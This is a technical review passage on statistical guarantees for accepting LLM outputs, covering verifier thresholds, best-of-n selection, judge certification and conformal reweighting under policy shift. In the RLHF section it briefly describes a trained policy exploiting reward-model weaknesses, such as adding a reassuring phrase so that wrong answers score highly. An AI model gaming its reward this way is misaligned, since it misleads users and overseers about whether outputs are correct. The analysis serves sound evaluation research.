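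Real test sets are too small to show whether a given certificate is wrong, so Balaji simulated scores with a known error rate. Scores for correct and incorrect traces were normally distributed with the same spread, but correct traces had a higher mean. The verifier's quality is measured by its AUC, the probability that a random correct trace outscores a random incorrect one. Each row below uses 20,000 calibration draws.

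| Base error | AUC | Calibration traces | Target | Draws with a certificate | Wrong, among all draws | Wrong, among certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.82 | 154 | 12% | 56% | 0.14% | 0.3% |
| 16% | 0.71 | 154 | 12% | 11% | 0.18% | 1.6% |
| 9% | 0.66 | 153 | 6.8% | 1.9% | 0.27% | 15% |
| 16% | 0.71 | 154 | 8% | 0.5% | 0.26% | 52% |
| 22% | 0.76 | 78 | 11% | 0.4% | 0.25% | 69% |

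The overall failure rate never exceeded 0.3%, far below the permitted 10%, but more than two thirds of the certificates in the last row were wrong. This is because the certification floor in that setting is 46 traces, or 59% of the calibration set. Accepting the top 59% of outputs gives a true selective error of 10.9%, against a target of 11%, and accepting more than about 60% exceeds the target. The rule can therefore certify only thresholds whose true error is close to the target or above it, and only when the calibration set happens to contain unusually few errors (own arithmetic).

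These failures were small. In the table's 69% case, the median wrong certificate had a true error about 11% above its target, or roughly 12% instead of 11%. The 69% is based on only about 72 certificates (own arithmetic).

On the real GSM8K data, with the target at 75% of the base error, 15 of the 21 pairs produced a certificate in at most 10% of runs. For those pairs, the guarantee does not limit how often an issued certificate is wrong. The average acceptance rate was 5% because the rule usually abstained, though it tended to accept a large share of traces when it did issue a certificate. Balaji recommends reporting the probability of issuing a certificate alongside the acceptance rate.

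Across the seven models, with alpha equal to the base error, acceptance rose with the verifier's AUC but had no clear relation to the model's accuracy. The probe accepted about 1.8 times as many traces as confidence and 3.3 times as many as the J-lens. Replacing the binomial bound with either of two other standard bounds lowered average acceptance from 21% to 16% with one and 9% with the other. Dividing delta by 20 reduced acceptance more than the binomial bound did.

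### FS-floor

Fixed-sequence testing avoids this division, but the usual order fails for selective error. The strictest threshold accepts too few traces to pass, so testing stops immediately. With nine accepted traces, for example, no result can certify a target below 23%. Balaji's FS-floor procedure changes the starting point:

1. Use the training problems to find the scores that separate the top 2%, 4% and so on up to 100% of traces. These scores are the candidate thresholds.
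2. Compute the certification floor for a single test at the full delta. For alpha = delta = 0.10 it is 22 traces instead of 51 (own arithmetic).
3. Start at the first threshold that should accept at least c times this number of calibration traces, where c is between 1 and 4.
4. Run the fixed-sequence test from there towards more lenient thresholds until one fails. The last threshold to pass is the certificate.

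A threshold is bad if its true error exceeds alpha. The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if it certifies the first bad one in its sequence, which happens with probability at most delta. The proof requires only that the thresholds, their order and the starting point do not depend on the calibration labels or scores.

Starting exactly at the floor is usually a mistake because a single wrong trace then ends the search. Balaji chooses c before calibration by simulating the procedure with the verifier's AUC and base error from the training problems. With 154 calibration traces and a 12% target, the single-test floor is 19 traces. If c is 4, testing starts at the threshold that accepts the top 50%, or about 77 traces, and this threshold passes with up to five errors (own arithmetic).

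FS-floor accepted more traces than the original rule for all 21 pairs at every relative target. When the target was 75% of the base error, average acceptance rose from 5% to 16%, and the share of runs with a certificate rose from 10% to 28%. Only four pairs still produced certificates in 10% of runs or fewer. Balaji developed FS-floor after the first experiments, so an independent dataset would be a stronger test of these gains.

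FS-floor accepts more outputs by using more of the permitted failure probability. In the simulations, it failed in up to 5.5% of draws. With a good verifier (AUC 0.82) and a 12% target, the share of issued certificates that were wrong rose from 0.3% to about 6%. With a weaker verifier (AUC 0.71) and an 8% target, it fell from 52% to about 18% (own arithmetic, from the reported rates). FS-floor therefore makes the worst cases less misleading, but an operator with a good verifier gets somewhat less reliable certificates along with more accepted outputs.

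More labels help only if the verifier is good enough. In simulations with a base error of 16% and a target of 12%, a verifier with an AUC of 0.76 was certified in most draws once there were about 200 calibration problems, and FS-floor accepted half of all traces once there were about 500. With an AUC of 0.66, FS-floor accepted fewer than half even with 3,000 problems.

### Moving the threshold to another task

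Balaji next applied the GSM8K verifiers and thresholds, unchanged, to questions about science, common sense and logic. The guarantee no longer applies, because the new questions are not exchangeable with the calibration problems. In 45 of the 72 combinations of model, verifier and task, the model's base error on the new task was above the target. The error among accepted traces exceeded the target in 40 of those 45 combinations and in none of the other 27.

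The thresholds barely lowered the error rate. The error among accepted traces was typically 94% of the new task's base error. On the logic tasks, for instance, Qwen2.5-7B had a base error of 41% against a target of 22%. The probe's threshold accepted 39% of the model's traces, and 40% of those were wrong.

### Selecting the best of 32

For the selection test, Balaji generated up to 64 traces per problem with Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-4B on GSM8K problems that the verifiers had not seen. The analysis used 32 traces per problem, with 149 problems for Qwen3.5-4B and 243 for Qwen3-4B. In each of 1,000 runs, Balaji calibrated a threshold on half of the problems, using one unselected trace from each, and applied it to the highest-scoring of n traces for each problem in the other half. The target error rates were 16% for Qwen3.5-4B and 10% for Qwen3-4B, slightly below their base error rates of 20% and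 11% on these problems.

Only four model-verifier pairs produced certificates in at least 2% of runs. The last three columns give the error among accepted traces divided by the target, pooled over the runs that produced a certificate.

| Model and verifier | Runs with a certificate | n = 1 | n = 8 | n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 4.5% | 0.87 | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3-4B, confidence | 9.3% | 0.78 | 0.91 | 1.12 |
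| Qwen3.5-4B, confidence | 3.1% | 0.92 | 1.14 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, probe | 13.6% | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.69 |

In the first three rows, selection raised the error from below the target to above it. The absolute errors at n = 32 were about 15%, 11% and 20%. A single random trace with no filter was wrong 11%, 11% and 20% of the time, so best-of-32 followed by a certified threshold was no more reliable than one unfiltered sample (own arithmetic). This is likely because the highest of 32 scores usually passes a threshold set on single traces, even on hard problems that the filter would otherwise have withheld.

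The rise is much smaller than the worst case for best-of-n, which occurs only when wrong traces systematically outscore correct ones. These verifiers mostly ranked traces better than chance, and most of the traces were correct.

The evidence is thin. The four rows are based on 45, 93, 31 and 136 certificates, all from overlapping splits of the same problems (own arithmetic). A run is more likely to issue a certificate when the easier problems happen to fall in the calibration half, which leaves harder ones for testing. This inflates the errors in every column, but it cannot alone explain why they rise across each row, because all columns in a row use the same certificates and test problems (own inference). Both models have about 4 billion parameters, and mathematics problems with a single checkable answer may not represent other tasks.

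The error among accepted traces exceeded the target in at most 5.6% of all runs, including those that accepted nothing. This is below delta, even though the guarantee does not apply to selected traces. In three of the four rows, the failure rate could not have reached 10%, because fewer than 10% of runs issued a certificate. A developer who monitored only the overall failure rate would not see that selection had made the certificates unreliable.

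Selection also affected accuracy before any threshold was applied. With the probe on Qwen3-4B, the accuracy of the selected trace peaked at n = 2 and was about 3 points lower at n = 32. With the probe on Qwen3.5-4B, it rose steadily, by 7.7 points according to the paper's text but 3.8 according to its appendix. Gui, Shao and colleagues found no statistically supported decline on GSM8K with four reward models and up to 256 answers per problem. Balaji trained the verifiers on just over 100 problems per model, which may explain why they were easier to exploit (own inference).

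### Calibrating on the selected traces

Selection-conditional calibration fixes this problem. For each calibration problem, the developer generates n traces and labels only the one with the highest reward score. The calibration and test traces then come from the same selection process, as Jin and Ren's theory requires, and the binomial guarantee holds again for every n. Each calibration problem still needs only one label but requires n times as much sampling.

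At n = 32, the average acceptance rate fell to 0.5% or less in three of the four cases. It dropped from 5.4% to 0.5% for confidence on Qwen3-4B, from 2.6% to less than 0.1% for the probe on the same model, and from 1.9% to 0.2% for confidence on Qwen3.5-4B. These averages count abstentions as zero.

The low rates are largely a correct response to the effect of selection. In these three cases, best-of-32 had not brought the error of the selected traces below the target, so the rule could not accept them all. It had to find a more reliable subset among traces that all had high scores already, using only 74 or 122 labels (own inference).

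For the probe on Qwen3.5-4B, acceptance rose from 9% to 22%. Selection lowered that model's error to about 12%, below the 16% target, so even accepting every selected trace would have met the target. Balaji ran these tests with the original 20-threshold rule, and it is unknown how much acceptance FS-floor would recover under selection.

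## Two procedures that certify the chosen candidate

Calibrating on best-of-n winners restores the guarantee, but the threshold is valid for only that value of n. Rho and Lee instead calculate how much to raise the threshold as n grows. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to certify a language model's choice among a fixed number of candidates.

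### The option to reject every candidate

Rho and Lee's reward model treats rejecting every output as one more option, with a score of zero. It assumes that each option has a fixed value plus random noise, and that the annotator takes the option with the highest total. The probability of choosing output y is then

exp(R(x, y)) / (1 + sum of exp(R) over all the outputs shown).

The 1 in the denominator is exp(0), the term for rejection. With this term, adding a constant to every output's score changes the predicted rate of rejection, so the data can determine that constant, which ordinary comparisons cannot. R is the log odds of choosing the output over rejection. A score of 0 means even odds, and a score of 0.748 means a 68% chance that the annotator prefers the output to rejection (own arithmetic).

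The zero point differs by prompt, since annotators tolerate more errors in a poem than in a factual answer. It also depends on how often annotators reject every output they see, so Rho and Lee warn against rebalancing the training data. Suppose annotators see two outputs at a time and reject both in 20% of cases. If a developer resamples the data until rejections make up half of it, every fitted score falls by 1.39 (my calculation from their formula). An output with a true score of 1 then falls below zero and appears unacceptable.

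### A threshold that rises with n

Most of best-of-n's false acceptances occur on prompts where the policy rarely produces an acceptable output, so Rho and Lee calibrate only on these hard prompts. They generated 150 outputs for each of 500 prompts and counted how many had a positive reward score. A prompt is hard if a binomial test at the 1% level rejects the hypothesis that at least 5% of its outputs would have a positive score. A hard prompt therefore has at most one positive score among its 150 outputs (own arithmetic).

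Let F(r) be the share of all hard-prompt scores that are at or below r. The highest of n independent scores is at or below r with probability F(r)^n. A single output is rejected at a threshold of zero with probability F(0). To keep the same rejection probability for the best of n, the threshold t(n) must satisfy

F(t(n))^n = F(0), so t(n) is the score at quantile F(0)^(1/n).

If this gives a negative number, the rule uses zero. In the table, the thresholds for 4 and 32 candidates are from Rho and Lee. I calculated the quantiles, assuming that every hard prompt had exactly one positive score, which makes F(0) equal to 149/150.

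| Candidates | Quantile of hard-prompt scores | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.33% | 0 |
| 4 | 99.83% | 0.260 |
| 32 | 99.98% | 0.748 |

If the threshold stayed at zero, best-of-32 would accept an output on 19% of these prompts, compared with 0.7% for a single draw (own arithmetic).

### Sampling in small batches

The system doesn't always need all 32 candidates. "Best of mini-N in-loop" splits the budget into batches and checks after each one:

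1. Generate a batch of candidates and add them to those already drawn.
2. Take the candidate with the highest reward score so far.
3. If its score is above the threshold for the number drawn so far, return it and stop.
4. Otherwise draw the next batch. When the budget runs out, abstain or return the best candidate anyway.

With two batches of 16, the threshold is 0.599 for the first batch and 0.748 for the second. A candidate that scores 0.65 is therefore accepted in the first batch but rejected in the second.

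Each check is another chance to accept a bad output, and the formula for t(n) accounts for only one check. With L equal batches, the probability of rejecting everything on a hard prompt is F(0) to the power 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/L. Two batches raise the acceptance rate on hard prompts from 0.7% to 1.0%, and eight batches of four raise it to 1.8% (own derivation and arithmetic).

Rho and Lee call this version the guardrail. A faster version, the accelerator, keeps the threshold at zero and stops at the first batch that contains a positive score.

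Both procedures were tested on film reviews. A 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 model, fine-tuned to write positive reviews, continued existing reviews from their opening words. A sentiment classifier stood in for human judgment. A review was acceptable if the classifier rated it more likely positive than not, and the training preferences were the classifier's scores plus random noise. The text gives 1,000 test prompts, but the published counts add up to 2,000. I calculated the rates below from those counts.

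| | Best-of-32, threshold 0 | Guardrail, 2 × 16 | Accelerator, 2 × 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable outputs accepted | 210 | 63 | 225 |
| Acceptable outputs rejected | 74 | 548 | 73 |
| Acceptance rate | 87.5% | 55.8% | 86.8% |
| Selective error | 12.0% | 5.6% | 13.0% |
| Joint error | 10.5% | 3.2% | 11.3% |

The guardrail prevented 147 false acceptances but rejected an additional 474 acceptable outputs, about three for each error avoided. The baseline's threshold was zero and the guardrail's was 0.6 or higher, so the result doesn't show whether the batches or the formula did better than plain best-of-32 would with a higher threshold. The accelerator cut the average time per prompt by 23%, from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds, with slightly more false acceptances.

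### A plug-in threshold

The guardrail has no finite-sample guarantee. Rho and Lee use a plug-in estimate, meaning they put an estimate of F into the formula and treat it as exact. Nothing in the calculation corresponds to alpha or delta.

The estimate depends on very few scores. About one hard-prompt score in 4,800 lies above the threshold for 32 candidates. If 50 of the 500 prompts were hard, they produced 7,500 scores, and one or two of these determined the threshold (own arithmetic).

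The calibration also uses no trusted labels. Whether a prompt counts as hard depends on how many positive scores the reward model gives its outputs. If the model wrongly gives positive scores to many bad outputs for a prompt, that prompt does not count as hard and has no influence on the threshold. A guardrail is most needed on such prompts (own inference).

Hard prompts in deployment may also differ from those in calibration. Suppose 1% of outputs on the new hard prompts score above 0.748, instead of 0.02%. A single check on 32 candidates then accepts an output for 27.5% of these prompts (own arithmetic). Rho and Lee's test set shows a milder version of the problem. The guardrail accepted 15.8% of the unacceptable outputs, far above the 1% or so that the formula implies for hard prompts. Most of those outputs probably came from difficult prompts with more than one positive score in 150,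 which the calibration had excluded (own inference).

A developer could keep the rising thresholds and still obtain a certificate, for example by multiplying them all by a common factor chosen with Learn-then-Test. The developer would run the complete loop on labelled prompts for each factor on a fixed list, so that each prompt gives one result per factor, as in conformal language modeling (own derivation).

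In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) measured how often a threshold chosen without a statistical test meets its target. A language model judge predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and the system accepts the prediction if the judge's confidence is above a threshold. They wanted at least 90% of accepted predictions to agree with the majority of human annotators. Using 500 labelled comparisons of summaries from the TL;DR dataset, they first set GPT-4's threshold at the lowest value where observed disagreement was under 10%. This plug-in rule accepted 57.7% of comparisons but met the target in only 47.5% of 1,000 random splits. They then used fixed-sequence testing at delta = 0.1 to set thresholds for a chain of three judges, which passes a comparison to a stronger model when a weaker one is unsure. The chain accepted 55.7% of comparisons and met the target in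 90.8% of splits.

To measure the judge's confidence, Jung and colleagues prompt it five times, each time with five examples of one annotator's preferences, and average the resulting probabilities. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, this reduced the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its rate of agreement with people from 22 percentage points to about 10.

### Confidence with many candidates

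Li and colleagues extended this method from two candidates to 5, 10 or 20. They found that the judge's confidence, the average probability it gives to its top choice, becomes a poor predictor of agreement as the number of candidates grows.

They measure this with a ranking loss. They compute the agreement rate above each of 20 evenly spaced confidence thresholds, and the loss is the share of threshold pairs in which the stricter threshold has lower agreement. A loss of 0 means that agreement never falls as the threshold rises, and a random order would give 0.5. For the judge Qwen2.5-72B on TL;DR, the loss was 0.14 with 5 candidates, 0.24 with 10 and 0.34 with 20. For Llama-3-8B on Chatbot Arena, a set of real conversations with chatbots, it reached 0.46 with 20.

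Li and colleagues attribute this to dilution, since the probabilities must add up to 1 over more candidates. The order changes because some prompts have more close competitors than others, so confidence does not fall by the same factor on every prompt. Suppose two prompts have ten candidates each (own example). On the first, the judge gives 50% to its top candidate and 45% to the runner-up, while on the second it gives 40% to its top candidate and under 7% to each of the others. The first top candidate has the higher probability, but the second is the safer choice. In Li and colleagues' simulation, each additional candidate has a 20% chance of being a close competitor, so a prompt with 20 candidates has about four.

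Part of the measured loss may be noise, because very few prompts remain above the strictest thresholds and the ranking loss gives those thresholds the same weight as the others (own inference).

### A shortlist, then a choice

Localize-Then-Decide has two stages. The first finds a shortlist size k:

1. For each of m calibration prompts, rank the candidates by the judge's average probability and record the rank of the one that people preferred.
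2. Sort these ranks and let k be the one in position (m + 1)(1 − alpha), rounded up.
3. For a new prompt, keep the top k candidates.

This is split conformal prediction with the rank as the conformal score, so the shortlist contains the preferred candidate with probability at least 1 − alpha, averaged over calibration draws. With 99 calibration prompts and alpha = 0.1, k is the 90th smallest rank of the preferred candidate. In an invented example where the preferred candidate came first on 50 prompts, second on 25, third on 17 and lower on 7, k is 3.

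The second stage picks the highest-scoring candidate on the shortlist and measures its confidence by the margin between that candidate's score and the runner-up's. The system abstains if this margin is below a threshold. Fixed-sequence testing sets the threshold using only the calibration prompts whose shortlist contains the preferred candidate. Among these prompts, the error rate of accepted choices must be at most epsilon, with confidence 1 − delta.

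An accepted choice is claimed to match the human preference with probability at least (1 − alpha)(1 − epsilon), which is 81% when alpha and epsilon are both 10%.

In the second stage, the ranking loss was at most 0.07 for the three main judges. This result isn't directly comparable with the one-stage method's, because the second stage uses a different confidence measure and excludes every prompt whose shortlist omitted the preferred candidate.

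### Acceptance rates and success rates

The main experiments used ten candidates per prompt, a target of 81% and delta = 0.1. They covered four datasets of about 3,000 prompts each and randomly split each dataset into calibration and test halves 1,000 times. The success rate is the share of splits in which agreement on accepted test prompts reached the target. The table gives results on TL;DR with the best of the three scoring rules. The last two columns list the one-stage result first and the two-stage result second.

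| Judge | Agreement with no filter | Acceptance rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 36% | 35% / 45% | 63.1% / 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 52% | 50% / 64% | 72.6% / 95.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 56% / 70% | 76.4% / 96.8% |

For these three judges, every two-stage variant succeeded in at least 90% of splits on every dataset, while the one-stage variants succeeded in 47.6% to 79.3%. With Qwen2.5-72B on TL;DR, the one-stage success rate fell from 82% to 50% as the number of candidates rose from 5 to 20, while the two-stage rate stayed at 91% or above.

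Fixed-sequence testing is valid in any order fixed in advance, so agreement that rises and falls with confidence should lower the acceptance rate and leave the one-stage guarantee intact. Li and colleagues conclude instead that the guarantee breaks because agreement no longer rises with confidence. Chance in the test half could reduce a measured success rate from 90% to roughly 80%, but a rate of 47.6% needs another explanation (own derivation and arithmetic).

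The published numbers also conflict with each other. With Llama-3-8B on Chatbot Arena, the simplest one-stage variant averaged 74% agreement across splits, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, yet 47.6% of splits reportedly reached 81%. For nearly half of the splits to be at least 7 points above the average, the standard deviation would have to exceed 6 points (own arithmetic).

Another conflict concerns the variant that uses the judge's average probability in both stages. The judges' first choices were right far less than 90% of the time, so the shortlist must have at least two members. It therefore always includes the favourite and the runner-up, and shortening it changes neither the choice nor the margin. This means the one-stage and two-stage versions rank prompts in the same order and differ only in the cutoff for accepting them. On TL;DR with Llama-3-8B, the one-stage version accepted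 31% of prompts with 78% agreement, and the two-stage version accepted 39% with 84%. The extra 8% of prompts would need an agreement rate of 107% (own arithmetic), which is impossible.

These conflicts make the reported advantage of two stages unreliable until someone reproduces it. The printed algorithm adds to the doubt because it starts with a threshold of minus infinity and stops at the first failed test. If the strictest threshold fails, the system therefore accepts every prompt when it should abstain. The experiments can't have followed the algorithm in this respect, because acceptance rates stayed well below 100% and varied little between splits (own inference).

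### Misses among the accepted prompts

The proof of the 81% bound writes the probability that an accepted choice is right as a product:

P(right | accepted) = P(right | accepted, preferred candidate on shortlist) × P(preferred candidate on shortlist | accepted).

The second stage bounds the first factor. The first stage limits shortlist misses to 10% of all prompts, but the second factor covers only accepted prompts, where the misses could be concentrated. If the system accepts 45% of prompts, up to 10%/45% = 22% of the accepted prompts could be misses, and the bound falls from 81% to 70%. If it accepts 70%, the bound is 77% (own arithmetic).

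To rule this out, Li and colleagues assume that the miss rate never rises as the required margin increases. They state that the end-to-end bound depends on this assumption but the shortlist guarantee does not. In all six combinations of judge, dataset and number of candidates they tested, the miss rate fell steadily as the margin increased. For Llama-3-8B on TL;DR with five candidates, it was 9.6% over all prompts and 0.6% among those with a margin of at least 0.8.

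That is good evidence for these datasets, but a judge with a strong bias could violate the assumption. Suppose a judge strongly favours long answers, and people prefer the shortest answer on a tenth of prompts. On those prompts, the judge would rank the preferred answer last and choose a long one by a wide margin, so the misses would be among the prompts it is most likely to accept (own example).

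*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2025) avoids the assumption by reversing the order. It first accepts a fixed share of inputs by confidence, then calibrates prediction sets on the accepted calibration examples alone, which directly bounds the miss rate among accepted inputs. It computes the confidence threshold from the calibration inputs and the test input together, treating them all alike, because with a threshold based only on calibration data, the accepted test input would no longer be exchangeable with the accepted calibration examples. This requires a new calculation for every test input.

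### One calibration set for both stages

Li and colleagues use the same labelled prompts to set the shortlist size, k, and the margin. Their proof, in the appendix, does not account for this reuse. They take the number of errors among accepted calibration prompts to follow a binomial distribution, which would be correct if k were fixed in advance. But k depends on where the preferred candidates ranked on those prompts, and the errors are counted using the same labels. With 1,500 calibration prompts, k is probably the same in nearly every split, so the practical effect should be small. With 100 prompts, the effect could be larger (own inference).

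The proof has a second gap. Its conclusion is that the final bound holds with probability 1 − delta over calibration draws, but the shortlist's coverage guarantee holds only on average over those draws. Suppose a shortlist of three contains the preferred candidate on only 87% of prompts. With 99 calibration prompts and a 90% target, the rule still gives a shortlist of three or fewer in about 16% of draws (own arithmetic).

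The earlier *Two-stage Risk Control with Application to Ranked Retrieval* (2024) also sets both thresholds on the same data, but claims a finite-sample guarantee only for the first stage. For the second, it proves risk control only in the limit of a large calibration set.

A developer can account for the reuse with a Bonferroni correction over every possible shortlist size. *ShiftGuard* (2026) uses this approach for image classification, dividing a tolerated failure probability of 5% among 315 combinations of method, threshold and labelling budget. With ten shortlist sizes and delta = 0.1, each test would run at level 0.01. Certifying an epsilon of 10% would then require at least 44 accepted prompts, up from 22, even if none contained an error (own arithmetic).

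A simpler repair closes all these gaps. The developer chooses k on separate labelled prompts and then treats the shortlist as part of the frozen scoring rule. On the remaining prompts, the developer applies fixed-sequence testing to the overall error rate of accepted choices, with a target of 19%. Any choice that differs from the human preference counts as an error, including cases where the shortlist missed the preferred candidate. This procedure needs no assumption about margins and no coverage guarantee for the shortlist, and 11 error-free accepted prompts can be enough for a certificate (own derivation and arithmetic).

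### When the best candidate is unacceptable

Even a valid version of this certificate covers only agreement about which candidate is best, and the best of ten may still be unacceptable. If all ten candidates are unacceptable on 30% of prompts, and the judge is as confident on those prompts as on the others, then 30% of accepted choices are unacceptable even with perfect agreement (own arithmetic).

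The experiments could not reveal this problem because they had no label for acceptability. Li and colleagues built their candidate sets from existing pairwise comparisons. Each set always includes the preferred candidate, which is the answer annotators chose most often. Where a prompt had too few answers, other language models wrote more, imitating the style of an answer that people had not preferred. This was meant to keep the new answers from being better than the preferred one, but no person compared them. Candidates sampled from a single policy may be much closer in quality, which would make the best one harder to identify (own inference).

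Rho and Lee's rejection option could supply the missing label. Annotators would choose among the ten candidates and "none is acceptable", and the judge would rank all eleven options. The system would abstain whenever "none" ranked first or the margin was too small. An accepted candidate that matched the annotator's choice would be both the best and acceptable, so a certificate on agreement would also bound the selective error (own derivation). Rho and Lee note that the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset already includes a label for cases where neither response is valid, but that its creators removed those examples before training.

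## Reweighting calibration data for a policy tilted toward high scores

Best-of-n picks among a model's samples and leaves the model unchanged. Developers also train models on reward scores, which changes the probability of every output. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the usual objective, which is to maximise

average reward score − τ × KL divergence from the base policy.

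An output's likelihood ratio is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the base policy. The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of this ratio over the new policy's outputs, measured in nats. Liu and colleagues explain that without the KL penalty, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses of the reward model.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, writes out the exact solution, here in terms of τ:

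π_new(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x).

The number Z(x) makes the probabilities of all outputs y for prompt x sum to 1. Statisticians call a policy of this form an exponential tilt. A smaller τ moves more probability to high-scoring outputs. Training algorithms only approximate this policy.

### Fixed labels, shifting scores

Training changes how often each output appears, but the label of a given prompt and output stays the same. For example, a wrong answer about a drug dose is wrong no matter which policy writes it. Training therefore causes covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs (here, the prompt together with the full text of the output) changes but the distribution of labels given the input does not.

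The reward score alone may not determine how likely an output is to be acceptable under the new policy, because many outputs share the same score and the new policy can produce them in different proportions. On a single prompt, an exact tilt multiplies the probability of all outputs with the same score by the same factor, so the share of acceptable outputs at each score stays the same. Across prompts, that share can change. Suppose easy and hard prompts are equally common, and base-policy scores are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 2 on easy prompts and 0 on hard ones. Among outputs that score 3, 95% are acceptable on easy prompts and 40% on hard ones. Under the base policy, only 1.8% of the outputs that score 3 come from hard prompts, so 94% are acceptable overall. A tilt with τ = 0.5 raises both means by 2. Half of the outputs that score 3 then come from hard prompts,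 and only 67.5% are acceptable overall (own example and arithmetic).

A trained policy can also depart from the exact tilt by favouring some outputs over others with the same score. Suppose the reward model gives higher scores to answers containing a certain reassuring phrase. The base policy may rarely use the phrase in a wrong answer, while the trained policy may have learned to add it everywhere. The phrase can then raise many wrong answers to a score that only good answers used to reach (own example). A threshold calibrated on the base policy's scores is therefore unreliable for the new policy. Correcting it requires knowing how much the probability of each complete output has changed.

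### Weighting by the likelihood ratio

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct split conformal prediction by giving each calibration example its likelihood ratio w as a weight. With m calibration examples, example i gets the share

p_i = w_i / (w_1 + … + w_m + w_new),

and the new example gets p_new = w_new divided by the same total. The procedure places each share at that example's conformal score, except that the new example's share goes to infinity because its true score is unknown. It then finds the smallest score at or below which the shares add up to at least 1 − alpha. The prediction set contains every answer whose conformal score is no higher than this. If all the weights are 1, each share is 1/(m + 1), which gives ordinary split conformal prediction.

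The proof adapts the argument for exchangeable data. Each of the m + 1 examples now has a probability of being the new one that is proportional to its weight, rather than being equal for all of them. If training made output A four times as likely and left output B unchanged, A is four times as likely as B to be the new output. Tibshirani and colleagues call this property weighted exchangeability. As in the unweighted method, coverage is at least 1 − alpha on average over calibration draws.

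The same argument gives an acceptance rule for reward scores with a joint error of at most alpha (own derivation). The system accepts a new output if

(total weight of the unacceptable calibration outputs that score at least as high + w_new) / (total weight of all calibration outputs + w_new) ≤ alpha.

Among the earlier 99 calibration outputs, the three highest-scoring unacceptable ones scored 4.1, 3.8 and 3.5. Without weights, the system accepts a new output that scores 3.3 at alpha = 0.05. If the policy has been tilted with τ = 1, Z(x) is the same for every prompt, and the weights exp(r) of the 99 outputs add up to 1,000, then the three unacceptable outputs have weights of 60.3, 44.7 and 33.1, and the new output has a weight of 27.1. These four weights make up 165.3/1,027.1, or 16%, of the total weight, which exceeds alpha, so the system rejects the new output.

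The weighted rule now rejects every output. An output that scores above 3.96 has more than 5% of the total weight by itself. For any output that scores lower, the unacceptable one at 4.1 already has too much of the weight (own arithmetic). Unlike ordinary conformal risk control, the weighted rule makes it harder to accept an output that the new policy strongly favours.

The weights only need to be correct up to a common factor, because that factor cancels in the shares. Z(x) usually varies between prompts, so it doesn't cancel, and weights based on exp(r/τ) alone are wrong. A developer who has both models can avoid calculating Z(x) by directly computing the ratio of their probabilities for an output. Each probability is a product over the output's tokens, calculated with the same sampling settings as the system (own derivation).

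If the ratio is unknown, Tibshirani and colleagues estimate it from unlabelled data. They train a classifier to tell calibration inputs from new ones, then weight each input by the classifier's estimated odds that it is new.

They tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a target of 90% coverage and 5,000 random splits. To create a shift, they resampled the test data with an exponential tilt on two of the five input variables. Ordinary split conformal prediction covered 82.2% of the shifted test points. Weighting the calibration data raised coverage to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with weights estimated by logistic regression or random forests. Coverage varied more from split to split than it did without the shift, as it would with a smaller calibration set.

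*Robust Validation* (2020) applied exponential tilts to nine regression datasets and found that standard conformal intervals, which don't reweight the calibration data, often lost coverage even when the tilt was small.

### When the calibration data shape the policy

Tibshirani and colleagues assume that the new distribution was not chosen using the calibration data. Protein engineers often can't meet this condition. They may have only a few hundred measured proteins, so they train a model on all of them and use it to design the next one. If a measurement error makes the model overrate some feature, the same error steers the design toward proteins with that feature. In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (2022), Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues call this feedback covariate shift.

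The method computes what the engineer would have designed if the data had been different. Fitness is the property the engineer wants to increase, such as brightness.

1. Choose a possible fitness value for the designed protein.
2. Take measured protein i out of the data and put the designed protein in its place, with the chosen value as its measurement.
3. Retrain the model on these data and find the distribution of designs it would have produced.
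4. Weight protein i by its probability under this distribution divided by its probability under the original training distribution.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every measured protein. The designed protein's own weight uses the actual design distribution.
6. Include the chosen fitness value in the prediction set if the resulting conformal score is no higher than the weighted quantile.
7. Repeat everything for each value on a grid.

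The weighted argument requires treating every protein as though it could have been the designed one, and swapping the proteins does this. The set then contains the true fitness with probability at least 1 − alpha for any type of model, as long as the order of the training data doesn't matter.

The general method requires retraining the model for each combination of protein and possible value. Ridge regression, a form of linear regression, needs only m + 1 models because its predictions are linear in the chosen value. For 1,000 outputs with yes-or-no labels, a reward model would need about 2,000 versions, each with its own policy (own arithmetic). Splitting the data is more practical. If the calibration labels play no part in training the reward model or the policy, the problem is ordinary covariate shift. A developer who uses those labels to choose τ or a training checkpoint reintroduces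 the feedback (own inference).

### Bright proteins and virus shells

Fannjiang and colleagues first experimented on 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein. The brightness of every variant had been measured, so they could check every design. They trained ridge regression on 96, 192 or 384 random variants, then sampled a design with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted brightness). This is an exponential tilt of a uniform distribution, where λ corresponds to 1/τ. They repeated the procedure 2,000 times for each setting, with λ equal to 0, 2, 4 or 6.

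With a 90% target, coverage for blue fluorescence never rose above 92.4%, so the method was only slightly conservative. But the intervals widened as λ increased. At λ = 4 with 96 training proteins, and at λ = 6 with 96 or 192, many intervals spanned the full range of brightness in the data, so they were valid but uninformative about the design.

Weights for ordinary covariate shift, which ignore the feedback and have no guarantee here, often gave wider intervals than necessary. The difference shrank with more training data or a smaller λ, because replacing one protein then changed the design distribution less.

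Predicted brightness rose with λ for both blue and red fluorescence. For blue, designs also became more likely to have an interval lying entirely above the brightness of one parent protein. For red, this probability fell once λ exceeded 2 because uncertainty grew faster than predicted brightness, so the predictions alone would not have shown an engineer any reason to stop increasing λ.

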